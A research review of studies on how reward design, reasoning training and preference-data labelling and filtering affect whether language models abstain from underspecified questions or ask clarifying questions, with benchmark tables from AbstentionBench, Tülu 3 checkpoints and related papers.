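Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so researchers can check whether a model noticed missing information before it guessed. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a second language model to look for signs of this in the working. The researchers first trained two reasoning models with ordinary reinforcement learning that included problems with missing premises. Abstention rose from 21.1% to 63.6% for a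 Qwen model and from 18.6% to 52.7% for a DeepSeek model. But after training, the Qwen model noticed the gap in 77.8% of the problems and the DeepSeek model in 64.7%, so both still answered some problems after recognising that they lacked the necessary information.

To fix this, Gu and colleagues required the model to declare each problem answerable or unanswerable before trying to solve it, and to stop immediately if it chose "unanswerable". The reward included a point for a final response that matched the declaration and a one-point penalty for abstaining on a solvable problem, which discourages the model from declaring everything unanswerable. With this method, the models abstained in nearly 100% of cases where they had noticed a gap.

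Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found a similar pattern before any new training. The models needed at most about the first quarter of their reasoning to identify the missing information. They then carried on, often by estimating the missing number. The researchers fine-tuned four small reasoning models with each of three rewards:

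- The first rewarded only accuracy, meaning a correct answer to an answerable task or an abstention on an unanswerable one.
- The second also subtracted a penalty for long reasoning.
- The third, called SURE, penalised only the reasoning that came after the model had first mentioned the gap.

If the reasoning has n sentences and sentence k is the first to mention missing information, the SURE reward is

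0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (n − k) ÷ n,

where accuracy is 1 or 0. Suppose a model notices the gap in sentence 10. If it abstains after 12 sentences, it earns about 0.92. If it goes on for 40 sentences and then abstains, it earns 0.63. If it goes on for 40 sentences and then guesses, it earns 0.13.

| Reward | Reasoning on unanswerable tasks (tokens) | Change in accuracy on answerable tasks (points) |
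|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 1,261 | – |
| Accuracy only | 1,170 | −2 |
| Accuracy with length penalty | 243 | −9 |
| SURE | 591 | −3 |

All three rewards increased abstention, by 17.5 percentage points on average. The accuracy-only reward did so while barely shortening the reasoning, so efficiency can't explain the whole increase, although the paper's title attributes it to efficiency. SURE clearly adds a large saving in computation, with little loss of accuracy.

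The untrained models' behaviour is more relevant to filtering. Their reasoning mentioned the missing information early, which it shouldn't have done if they guessed because they had never learned to spot an incomplete request. They then kept working towards an answer, as one would expect if earlier training had rewarded them for producing answers. This suggests that they lacked the habit of stopping, which a reward can teach without making them any better at spotting gaps.

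A shortage of unclear prompts could still have contributed, since models that had seen such prompts earlier might have learned to stop. The experiment can't rule this out because all three rewards used the same data, about 60% of it unanswerable, and gave credit for abstaining. The prompt also included an instruction to stop as soon as the models found that information was missing. A cleaner test would apply the length penalty to solvable problems alone. If abstention still rose, long reasoning would itself be a cause of guessing.

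### Paying a model to say what is missing

"I don't know" gives the user nothing to act on. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) reused the problems from the hallucination tax study but gave a higher reward to refusals that explained what was missing. On an unanswerable problem, "I don't know" earned 0.3, and correctly explaining what was missing raised the reward to 1. Refusing a solvable problem brought a penalty of 1. One example asks for x² + y without defining y. A model that says y is undefined gets the full reward, while one that gives a different reason gets 0.3.

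A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way handled unanswerable questions about as well as much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. It had first been trained on 4,600 written examples, so reinforcement learning was not its only training. Liang and colleagues deliberately excluded ambiguous requests, and no user replied to the model. Their reward function comes close to rewarding clarifying questions, but it doesn't measure whether the answers would help.

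Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) tested this on software tasks. They took real bug reports and feature requests from SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark in which a coding agent must change a program to pass a set of tests. They had GPT-5 rewrite the reports to leave out certain kinds of information, such as error messages or software versions. This cut the agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7% in a sample of 700 rewritten reports.

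The researchers then trained CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters that reads an incomplete report and writes questions before the agent starts work. Running the agent after every set of questions would have been too expensive, so the reward scored the questions themselves. It averaged four measures:

- whether the report already contained the answers
- whether the questions were specific to this report and different from one another
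- whether the user could answer them, judged by whether the original report contained the information
- whether they asked for the kinds of information that had mattered most to the agent's success, with error messages and other signs of failure weighted highest

A set of questions that failed one check earned nothing for the later ones, which prevents some obvious tricks. Without the first check, for instance, a model could score well by asking about facts already in the report, since the user can answer those.

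In the final test, GPT-5 played the user. It had the original report and drew its answers from it.

| Who asked the questions | Tasks solved (%) | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4 | 0 |
| CLARITI's model after supervised fine-tuning only | 24.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6 | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8 | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent saw the original report | 41.6 | 0 |

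CLARITI led GPT-5 by only three of the 250 tasks, so the two are effectively tied. The main improvement is that CLARITI needed 41% fewer questions. It used 26% of its questions to ask about error information, compared with 10% for GPT-5.

Supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 example sets of questions had little effect on the agent's success. The fine-tuned model often asked generic questions or requested details already in the report. When the researchers removed the check for whether users could answer, success fell to 24.4%, hardly better than when the agent asked nothing. For this task at least, a filter that discarded examples of clarifying questions would have done little harm unless it also removed the unclear reports used for reinforcement learning.

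The user still has to read three questions, and by the researchers' measure only about 37% of CLARITI's questions had answers in the original report. GPT-5's share was the same, but it asked more questions, so it left the user with more that they couldn't answer. Real users might do better than the simulated one, because they could run the program again and copy an error message. But all the test reports were incomplete, so the results don't show whether CLARITI would ask unnecessary questions about a complete one.

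### Putting a price on each question

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, built the user's time into the reward. Their assistant could answer directly, answer several readings of the request, or ask one clarifying question first. The reward was

accuracy − α × number of questions − β × number of words in the answer,

with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. The values of α and β appeared in the prompt, so the assistant could learn to behave differently when questions or long answers were expensive. If a question would raise expected accuracy by 10 points, the assistant should ask when α is 2 and guess when α is 20.

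A second copy of the same Google model, Gemma 2 9B, played the user. It was given the intended reading and instructed to answer questions without simply stating it. The researchers generated many conversations for each request, chose the strategy that did best on average across all readings, and then trained the assistant on the best conversations. Selecting conversations by their individual scores alone would have rewarded lucky guesses.

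They trained and tested the assistant on AmbigQA, a set of trivia questions, and on PACIFIC, the set of conversations about company accounts.

| Requests that led to a question (%) | AmbigQA, ambiguous | AmbigQA, clear | PACIFIC, ambiguous | PACIFIC, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, with instructions and examples | 67 | 65 | 18 | 5 |
| Trained only on direct answers | 9 | 2 | 14 | 5 |
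| Trained with the full reward | 40 | 26 | 43 | 21 |

The full training reduced asking on AmbigQA, where the original model had asked almost indiscriminately, and increased it on PACIFIC. Accuracy on ambiguous requests rose from 16.2 to 19.9 on AmbigQA and from 55.3 to 65.7 on PACIFIC. On AmbigQA, the trained assistant asked a question 55% of the time when there was no penalty for asking, 43% when the penalty was 2 points per question, and 18% when it was 20. The original model asked more as the penalty rose.

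The middle row shows the version that, in these experiments, comes closest to keeping ambiguous prompts and pairing them with guesses. Berant and colleagues included it only to teach the model the right answer format. They trained it on the best direct answers to both ambiguous and clear requests, and its rate of asking clarifying questions about ambiguous trivia fell from 67% to 9%. This fits the theory that training on direct answers to ambiguous prompts teaches a model not to ask. But the effect was much smaller on PACIFIC, and they did not train a version on direct answers to clear requests alone, which might have reduced asking just as much.

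The user faces at most one clarifying question per request, but the trained assistant still asked one for about a quarter of the clear trivia questions. This rate overstates the problem, because it averages over several penalties for asking, including zero, and even the best strategy the researchers could identify in hindsight asked for clarification on about 20% of the clear questions. Their setup also gives every reading of a request equal weight, which exaggerates the value of asking.

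The researchers also filtered their own data, keeping AmbigQA questions only where Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed with the human label of ambiguous or clear. This removed some implausible readings, but it probably also removed ambiguity that the model couldn't detect, which is the kind an assistant most needs help with.

### Asking people who can stop answering

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* tested a trained assistant, Qwen3-8B, on real people. The assistant had to write a description from which another model would generate an image. The requests came from photo captions with 1 to 15 details removed, and the assistant's reward was the share of those details it recovered.

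A Gemini model played the user. It had the full caption and instructions to answer only what the assistant asked. In one version it answered every question, while in the other it could lose patience and stop at any point.

With a patient user and one question allowed per hidden detail, the original model recovered 27.7% of the details, and the model trained with patient users recovered 78.2%. When neither model could ask questions, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6% respectively, so training improved the model's questions rather than its guesses. Training with impatient users gave no clear advantage, even in tests with impatient users.

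In the study with people, 76 participants completed 456 rounds. In each round, they looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a matching image, and answered up to 15 questions from either the original model or the one trained with patient users. They could stop whenever they liked.

| Average per round | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time (seconds) | 534 | 440 |
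| Words in all questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The trained model produced better matches in less time, but each question was about 21 words longer and each answer about 17 words longer. The reward didn't penalize long questions, so the model could ask for more at once. The researchers suspect that participants stopped sooner because they felt they had said enough, but they may have stopped because long questions are tiring. The study didn't measure how much effort participants felt the exchanges took.

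The training also fixed the number of questions in advance, so the assistant never practised deciding when to stop. When the researchers let it decide in conversations with simulated users, it asked too few questions, and the share of hidden details it recovered was 7 to 13 percentage points lower than when it had to keep asking. It still recovered far more than the original model, which rarely asked anything when it had the choice.

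The training used 290 requests, which the researchers made from existing captions without recording any conversations with people. If the same method works for other tasks, a developer whose filter had removed every unclear prompt could create new ones by deleting details from the remaining clear prompts.

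## Changes in behaviour from one training stage to the next

Some developers of open models publish a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after each stage of training. If a model asks a clarifying question in response to 20% of unclear requests after supervised fine-tuning and 10% after preference training, something in preference training halved the rate. Comparing the checkpoints doesn't show which change was responsible, because the prompts, responses and training objective usually all change at once.

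Much can change between training stages, as it did for the open Olmo 3 models. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the developers started the 7-billion-parameter Instruct version from an already fine-tuned reasoning model and fine-tuned it on about 2.2 million examples. They added function-calling examples, removed the written reasoning and took responses from a different set of models. In the preference stage, they added multi-turn comparisons. Any of these changes could affect how often the model asks questions. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) calls its own checkpoint comparisons "observational contrasts" for this reason.

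To find out which property of a training stage matters, researchers need a second experiment that changes only that property. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) both compared stages and ran such an experiment, but for a different judgment, whether a human or an AI wrote a text. In two models with published checkpoints, the answers changed during supervised fine-tuning. Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to otherwise identical fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook texts but became systematically backwards on chat messages. A small change in the data can therefore have a large effect that differs between kinds of text. The main stage-by-stage studies of abstention and clarifying questions do not include such an experiment.

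### What AbstentionBench measures

AbstentionBench, published by Kirichenko and colleagues in June 2025, is the broadest of these studies. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions in total. The researchers tested 20 models, eight of which were base models (pretrained only) or checkpoints from later training stages. Their main measure is recall, which is how often a model abstained when it should have.

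The benchmark distinguishes two kinds of underspecification:

- In underspecified context, a passage or problem lacks a fact needed for the answer. One item says that a college counselor was advising Betty and James, then asks which of them wants to major in STEM.
- In underspecified intent, the question doesn't make clear what the user wants to know. An example is "when is the last time we missed the ncaa tournament?", which doesn't say which team "we" refers to.

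Clarifying questions are more useful for the second kind, because a basketball fan can name the team but probably nobody can say more about Betty and James.

A Llama model labelled each response as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time. Answers that cover several perspectives also count as abstentions, so a training stage can raise a model's score by making its answers more hedged, even if the model doesn't ask more questions.

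### Tülu 3 from the base model to the final version

Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and has a public checkpoint for each later stage. The table shows averages over the whole benchmark.

| Model and measure (%) | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters: abstention recall | 44 | 43 | 53 | 51 |
| 8 billion parameters: correct answers | 42 | 65 | 74 | 75 |
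| 70 billion parameters: abstention recall | 49 | 57 | 67 | 66 |
| 70 billion parameters: correct answers | 50 | 70 | 79 | 79 |

Abstention improved overall, and preference training added 10 points at both model sizes. But for underspecified context, recall dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning and ended up lower than in the base model.

Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that this drop may come from a general lack of prompts with underspecified context in the training data. This is close to the idea that filtering stops models from asking, but they didn't count such prompts, and a shortage could have causes other than filtering. In their audit, Djuhera and colleagues found hardly any unclear prompts among Tülu 3's mathematics problems. This gives the suggestion some support, since several of the tests of underspecified context are mathematics problems.

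Tülu 3's use of the CoCoNot dataset also suggests that training data affected its behaviour. CoCoNot contains requests that a model shouldn't simply fulfil, such as questions with false presumptions. Tülu 3's developers trained the model on one part of the dataset, and AbstentionBench uses another part as a test. Kirichenko and colleagues list this as a confounding factor, because the model had already been trained on similar questions. This training might also explain why abstention improved for some kinds of question but not for others. CoCoNot's underspecified questions come from a dataset that AbstentionBench uses to test intent, so Tülu 3 may have been trained on questions with unclear intent but on very few with missing context.

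The drop could also be partly due to how the base model behaves before fine-tuning. A base model continues text, and its 42% accuracy suggests it hasn't learned to answer questions reliably. Some of its apparent abstentions may be rambling replies that never reached an answer, and fine-tuning on any prompts would remove these. Training examples that always answer confidently could also teach a model to do the same when a fact is missing. The single-turn format of most of Tülu 3's data is a weaker explanation here, since a model needs only one turn to point out that the passage doesn't contain the answer.

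Meta also trained the same base models further, using repeated rounds of supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Its finished model with 8 billion parameters had a recall of 66%, compared with 51% for Tülu 3. With 70 billion parameters, Meta's model had a recall of 64% and Tülu 3 had 66%. Similar stages can thus lead to quite different results from the same base model, so the details of a stage matter at least as much as its type.

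The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, lowered recall by 2 points in the smaller model and 1 point in the larger one. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that a clear-cut reward for correct answers makes models worse at handling uncertainty. Drops this small could be noise, because the models' responses involved random sampling and the judge makes mistakes. Even if the drops are real, the effects of the prompts and the reward are hard to separate, because this stage used mathematics problems and instructions that a program can check and rewarded models for getting them right. Controlled experiments give better evidence that such prompts and rewards together can reduce abstention. In one, by Shi and colleagues, a model's refusals fell from 30% to 8%.

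### Counting questions in conversations

An older study, *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023), counted questions separately from other kinds of abstention. It used conversations between people, one of whom was an expert of some kind: an emotional supporter, an English teacher or someone persuading others to donate to charity. At each of the expert's turns, the researchers gave a model the conversation so far and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then labelled both the expert's original message and the model's.

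The labels separate clarifications, which check the meaning of something already said, from follow-up questions, which seek further information. As a rough test, a follow-up question sounds natural with "O.K." in front of it, as in "O.K. How much does your dog weigh?", but a clarification sounds odd, as in "O.K. Which Giants do you mean?" Both are clarifying questions in the usual, broader sense.

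Human supporters asked for clarification in about 3% of their messages and asked a follow-up question in 28%. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, never asked for clarification in these conversations and asked a follow-up question in 11% of its messages. To see where such gaps arise, the researchers compared open models at successive training stages, including two methods of preference training. DPO learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, while PPO here optimises a score based on people's preferences.

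| Share of supporter's messages (%) | Clarification | Follow-up question |
|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 3.05 | 27.87 |
| Llama 7B, base | 3.01 | 15.59 |
| Llama 7B, supervised fine-tuning | 2.24 | 15.21 |
| Llama 7B, then DPO | 2.11 | 11.21 |
| Llama 7B, then PPO | 2.58 | 12.12 |
| Mistral 7B, supervised fine-tuning | 0.47 | 20.03 |
| Mistral 7B, then DPO | 0.93 | 15.99 |

Supervised fine-tuning barely changed Llama's follow-ups, but DPO reduced them by 4 percentage points in both models. The figures for clarifications are much less certain because the counts are so small. The 100 conversations contain about 1,100 supporter messages, so Llama's fall from 2.24% to 2.11% is a difference of one or two messages. Mistral's clarifications doubled, from about 5 messages to 10. These results are therefore better evidence that preference training reduces follow-ups than that it reduces clarifications.

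The base version of Llama asked for clarification almost exactly as often as people did, which suggests that a model can learn some of this habit from pretraining alone. But its input included the human supporter's earlier questions in each conversation, so it may have been continuing that pattern. It also rarely asked in the same places as the human. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement, it scored 14 for clarifications, while two human counsellors scored 48 with each other, though their score is based on only four clarifications. DPO lowered Llama's score to 5. In Mistral, agreement with people fell as DPO training continued, while supervised fine-tuning had no clear effect.

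Shaikh and colleagues then searched UltraFeedback, the data they had used for Mistral's preference training. They found a question in 18.35% of the rejected responses and 13.77% of the preferred ones. Training on these pairs could teach a model to ask less even if nobody had removed an ambiguous prompt. They also point out that such training optimises one response at a time, so the single-turn format is a more plausible explanation here than it was for abstention.

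Preference training raised Tülu 3's abstention recall on AbstentionBench by 10 points. The increase doesn't necessarily conflict with these results, because the models, data and measures were different. Preference training tends to make responses longer, and AbstentionBench counts a long answer that presents several perspectives as an abstention. A model can therefore abstain more while asking fewer questions.

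Telling GPT-3.5 to ask questions when necessary, but not to overdo it, raised its follow-up questions from 11% to 42% of messages, well above the human rate. Its clarifying questions rose from none to about 1%, but it still didn't ask them where people did.

### The fall after reasoning training

The largest drops in AbstentionBench came from training models to write out long reasoning before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models from which their developers had made them:

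| Reasoning model and its starting point | Abstention recall (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B → DeepSeek R1 Distill | 66 → 46 | 78 → 81 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B → s1.1 | 71 → 43 | 75 → 80 |

Abstention recall fell by 20 and 28 percentage points. The average fall was 24 percentage points, though the paper reports it as 24%. In relative terms, recall fell by about a third.

Both developers used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates reasoning written by a stronger model, so a reward for correct final answers can have had only an indirect effect, through the stronger model's behaviour. The direct causes must lie in the training examples. If nearly all of them contain a solvable problem and reasoning that continues until it reaches an answer, the model could learn to reason the same way about a problem that has no answer. Prompt selection and response style would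 then both contribute, and comparing the models before and after fine-tuning can't separate their effects.

One of s1.1's responses shows the habit. The question asks how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down when it is 3 meters above the ground, but omits the ladder's length and the speed of its base. The model identified the length as missing and tried 5 meters, because textbook problems often use that length. It then tried other lengths and worked backwards from the multiple-choice options before eventually choosing one.

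The test may have made the drop look larger, because the researchers inserted the words "Final Answer:" after s1.1's reasoning, which encourages a definite answer. However, when they let the same model reason for longer, up to 4,096 tokens, it answered more questions correctly but its abstention stayed flat or got worse. Adding a system prompt that told models to ask for clarification when a question was unclear increased abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models. Part of the loss is therefore probably in the models' willingness to abstain, although Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can fix what they see as an inability to reason about uncertainty.

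### Does the pattern hold in newer models?

Removing ambiguous prompts from training data mostly does stop reasoning versions of open models from asking clarifying questions. In the 2026 study that introduced the SURE reward, Tsvilodub and colleagues compared six pairs of instruction-tuned and reasoning models, including versions of Qwen3, Olmo 3.1 and Phi-4-mini. The instruction-tuned models were better overall at abstaining from unanswerable questions than at answering the others correctly. The reverse was true of the reasoning models, even though the prompt told every model to abstain if information was missing.

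The researchers attribute the difference to reasoning training. But their main statistic is the gap between answering and abstaining, which would also widen if a reasoning model answered more questions correctly. And the two models in a pair aren't always the same model before and after that training. The smaller Olmo 3 Instruct model was trained from a fine-tuned reasoning model. If the 32-billion-parameter version in this study has the same history, that pair can't show what reasoning training did to an instruction-tuned model.

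*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) avoided this problem by using models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. Its questions covered features added to the video game *Minecraft* after a cut-off date, so a model should admit that it doesn't know. Without access to documents, switching reasoning on significantly reduced such admissions in 8 of 13 models, by 14 percentage points on average, and significantly increased them in none. Since both conditions used the same weights, the difference arose while the model was answering. Training could still be the underlying cause if it taught the model how to respond in reasoning mode.

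Many of the lost admissions became claims that the feature didn't exist. For instance, one model was asked about copper horse armor and replied that the game had no such item, so it would give no protection. When Thakur and colleagues counted these denials as abstentions, their finding about reasoning changed. The effect of reasoning varied between models when they could consult documents. The test concerns missing knowledge, so it provides little evidence about ambiguous requests.

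*When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), a study of robots that answer questions about their surroundings, likewise found that reasoning reduced abstention in models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, though it helped a smaller one slightly. The study also gives a reason to be careful with improvements after supervised fine-tuning, because models fine-tuned to abstain scored well with images and almost as well without them. They had learned to recognise the wording of unanswerable questions without checking whether the answer was visible.

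Later training stages don't always make models more likely to guess. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reports that in Olmo 3 Instruct, preference training increased both refusals and the number of claims that sources supported, and reinforcement learning then improved factual precision. The data used within a stage also matter. In the same paper, supervised fine-tuning alone, on responses rewritten to match what the model already knew, gave better precision than any of the Olmo checkpoints.

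The evidence on clarifying questions is also mixed. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) found that reasoning models weren't consistently better than instruction-tuned ones at clarification over several turns. In tests by He and colleagues, the recent GPT-5.6 Sol and the open reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B asked too often when given only the conversation, while the older GPT-4o asked too rarely. A fall in abstention after reasoning training therefore doesn't mean that newer models in general ask fewer questions.

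Frontier models may also have gone through training stages that the open models lack. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested whether adding a word such as "right?" to a question makes models more likely to agree. Recent frontier models resisted this pressure, but no checkpoint from four open training pipelines, including Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, showed any detectable resistance. The paper suggests that the frontier models may have had an additional training step, though the open checkpoints don't show what it was. A step missing from the open pipelines could also affect whether frontier models ask clarifying questions.

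## How human raters and reward models score clarifying questions

Preference training made follow-up questions rarer in the open models that Shaikh and colleagues compared. One possible reason is that raters usually compare a clarifying question with an answer before anyone has replied to the question, so they don't see whether it would have helped. This explanation doesn't depend on which prompts developers keep.

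### How a preference label is made

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how the chipmaker NVIDIA built an open dataset. Over 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, where people post their conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers collected two responses to each prompt, mostly from models. At least three people scored each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The difference between the two helpfulness scores shows which response a rater prefers.

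In the common Bradley–Terry version, a reward model gives each response a score r, and

chance that a rater prefers A to B = σ(r_A − r_B),

where σ is again a curve that rises from 0 to 1. If three raters in four prefer A, the scores should differ by about 1.1.

Suppose a user asks how long a football match lasts. One response says "90 minutes", and the other asks whether the user means soccer or American football. A rater who has soccer in mind sees a correct, complete answer next to a question that gives no information. A rater who has American football in mind may mark the answer down as wrong, but still can't see the correct answer (60 minutes of play) that the question would have led to. In the HelpSteer2 data, helpfulness and correctness scores have a correlation of 0.94. A clarifying question makes no claim that could be correct, so raters have little basis for scoring it.

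In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) conjecture that this kind of labelling makes models short-sighted. They add that raters may not know what the user wanted and may like long replies more than users do. They also suspect that clear prompts are over-represented in fine-tuning data, which is close to the concern about filtering out ambiguous prompts.

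In their simulation, asking questions first was the best strategy, but a rater who judged only the first turn would have ranked it last. Simulated users wanted films that met up to four requirements, but their requests often left some out. When GPT-4 began with a few questions, it scored zero in the first turn because it hadn't recommended anything. By the second turn, it scored well above the versions that had recommended films immediately, especially when the user's request had included at most one requirement.

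The simulated users answered every question truthfully, but the researchers acknowledge that real users might give up. The researchers didn't examine any raters' labels, so the link between labelling and GPT-4's behavior is still a conjecture.

### Labels that look one turn ahead

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected the same cause and changed the labels. Their method simulates several users who send the same request but expect different answers. If the model asks a question, each simulated user replies and the model then answers. The model's first response is scored by the share of users who end up with the answer they expected. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer is preferred.

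With one soccer fan and one American football fan, the scores for the football request might be:

| First response | Soccer fan ends up with | American football fan ends up with | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "90 minutes" | 90 minutes (right) | 90 minutes (wrong) | 0.5 |
| "Do you mean soccer or American football?" | 90 minutes (right) | 60 minutes (right) | 1.0 |
| "Is it a professional match?" | 90 minutes (right) | 90 minutes (wrong) | 0.5 |

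The useful question scores higher than the direct answer, while the useless one only ties with it, and the tie goes to the direct answer. If both users had meant soccer, the direct answer would have scored 1.0 and no question could have scored higher.

The researchers tested this on trivia questions from NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches that several people had answered, and AmbigQA, which adds answers for other readings of those questions. They first fine-tuned three small base models to ask clarifying questions, then had each model write six candidate questions per request and trained it to prefer the better ones. One copy used ordinary labels from a reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn comparisons, and another used the simulated replies. The table shows F1, which is higher when a model gives more of the expected answers and fewer wrong ones.

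| Answer score (F1) | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, fine-tuning only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, then ordinary labels | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, then labels from simulated replies | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Labels from simulated replies raised scores 5 to 7 points over fine-tuning, while ordinary labels helped Llama 2 and made little difference to the other models. But every model in the last three rows always asks a question, so the comparison shows that ordinary labels are poor at separating good questions from bad ones, not that they make a model stop asking.

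Zhang, Knox and Choi also trained models that could choose between asking and answering. Labels from simulated replies raised the share of requests that led to a question from 12% to 56% for Llama 2, from 40% to 57% for Llama 3 and from 43% to 61% for Gemma. F1 rose by 1 to 4 points. They didn't train a model to make this choice using ordinary labels, a comparison needed to test their explanation.

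The extra questions were also poorly targeted. Llama 2's decisions to ask or answer matched human judgments of which requests were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random decisions with the same share of questions. It did better at answering directly when a request was clear and it could answer it correctly (61.9%, against 55.4% at random).

The scoring rule may encourage too many questions, because it penalises a question only when it ties with a direct answer. If 19 users in 20 meant soccer, "90 minutes" would score 0.95 and the question 1.0, so training would favour asking. But if a wrong guess lost the user ten minutes and a question lost one, the assistant should answer, because guessing would lose only half a minute on average. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, address this more directly by rewarding a question for how much the user's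 reply raises the probability of the correct answer, and adding a bonus or a penalty depending on whether the request was labelled ambiguous.

Some evidence suggests that real people benefit from this kind of training. *CollabLLM* (2025) also rewards responses according to simulated later turns. Among 201 people who wrote documents with an AI assistant in its study, those who used the collaborative model were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time. Better questions may explain only part of these gains.

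### How an agreement filter removes ambiguous prompts

Raters can also disagree because they read a prompt differently. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the individual ratings in HelpSteer2 and in MultiPref, where four people compared each pair of responses. Raters disagreed about which response was better in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs, not counting cases where nobody had more than a slight preference.

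The researchers sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories, in four groups: task underspecification, response style, refusals and errors. In one underspecified prompt, a user writes "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a type of database). One response describes itself as a robust database, and the other shows a command prompt and waits for input. Underspecification contributed to 20% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 22% in HelpSteer2, while verbosity contributed to 38% and 44%. A disagreement could have several causes. These shares come from small, hand-labelled samples. If they hold for the full datasets, differing interpretations divided raters on about 8% of all MultiPref pairs and 5% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

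Reward models mostly fail to reflect disagreement among raters. One trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores put the two responses in a pair 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed, and 1.22 points apart when they disagreed. A language model trained with it would still get a clear reward for choosing one reading. Reward models that predict a single score were no better than chance at identifying the pairs raters disagreed on. Those that predict a spread of ratings did somewhat better, scoring up to 0.65 where chance is 0.5.

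Developers often discard response pairs on which raters disagree. For HelpSteer2, they recruited two more raters when the first three differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness, kept the three ratings that agreed most, and dropped the pair if too large a gap remained. This removed about 10% of the data. *Diverging Preferences*, which uses the unfiltered ratings, notes that the public version of HelpSteer2 therefore lacks the pairs with high disagreement. Unlike the Magpie filters, this process did not score prompts for clarity, but it could still remove a prompt that raters interpreted in different ways.

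*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar rule to a larger dataset. Three to five raters scored each pair of responses from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The researchers kept the three closest ratings and dropped the pair if these still differed by more than 2, reasoning that the task was probably "overly subjective" or raters had missed something.

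Suppose a user asks for the Giants' roster. The first response lists the San Francisco baseball team, and the second lists the New York football team.

| Ratings | Three closest | What happens to the pair |
|---|---|---|
| −3, −3, 3 | −3, −3, 3 | The filter drops it. |
| −3, −3, −3, 3, 3 | −3, −3, −3 | It stays, as a unanimous vote for baseball. |
| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | The average rounds to zero, so it counts as a tie and the reward model never sees it. |

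When five raters each firmly favor one of two readings of a prompt, at least three always agree, so the pair stays in the data and its label records only the majority's reading. For teaching a model to ask, this may be worse than deleting the prompt, because the data then pairs an ambiguous prompt with a response that guesses the meaning without asking and that every rater appears to have liked.

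The filter probably removed a modest number of ambiguous prompts. If underspecification accounts for the same share of the dropped HelpSteer2 pairs as of all HelpSteer2 disagreements, the filter removed about 2% of the dataset for that reason. Most of the pairs it removed would be ones where raters disagreed about length, format or taste. The taxonomy covers only pairs that divided raters, so it can't show whether ambiguous prompts are more common among the dropped pairs than among the rest.

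### Do raters and model judges mark questions down?

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, measured what raters rewarded in seven preference datasets. They trained a small network to find recurring differences between paired responses, and had a language model describe each difference in words. They then estimated how much each trait changed a response's chance of winning, with length held constant. These are the main results about clarifying questions:

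| Dataset | Trait of the response | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Gives specific help, including targeted clarifying questions | +6 |
| HH-RLHF | Avoids generic "tell me more" questions | +4 |
| HH-RLHF | Asks for clarification when the question is unclear | 0 |
| PRISM | Asks a follow-up question to clarify or elaborate | −5 |
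| Chatbot Arena | Answers immediately, without clarifying questions | −3 |
| Chatbot Arena | Asks clarifying questions or gives caveats before answering | −4 |
| Tülu 3 | Asks for clarification when information is missing or unclear | +4 |

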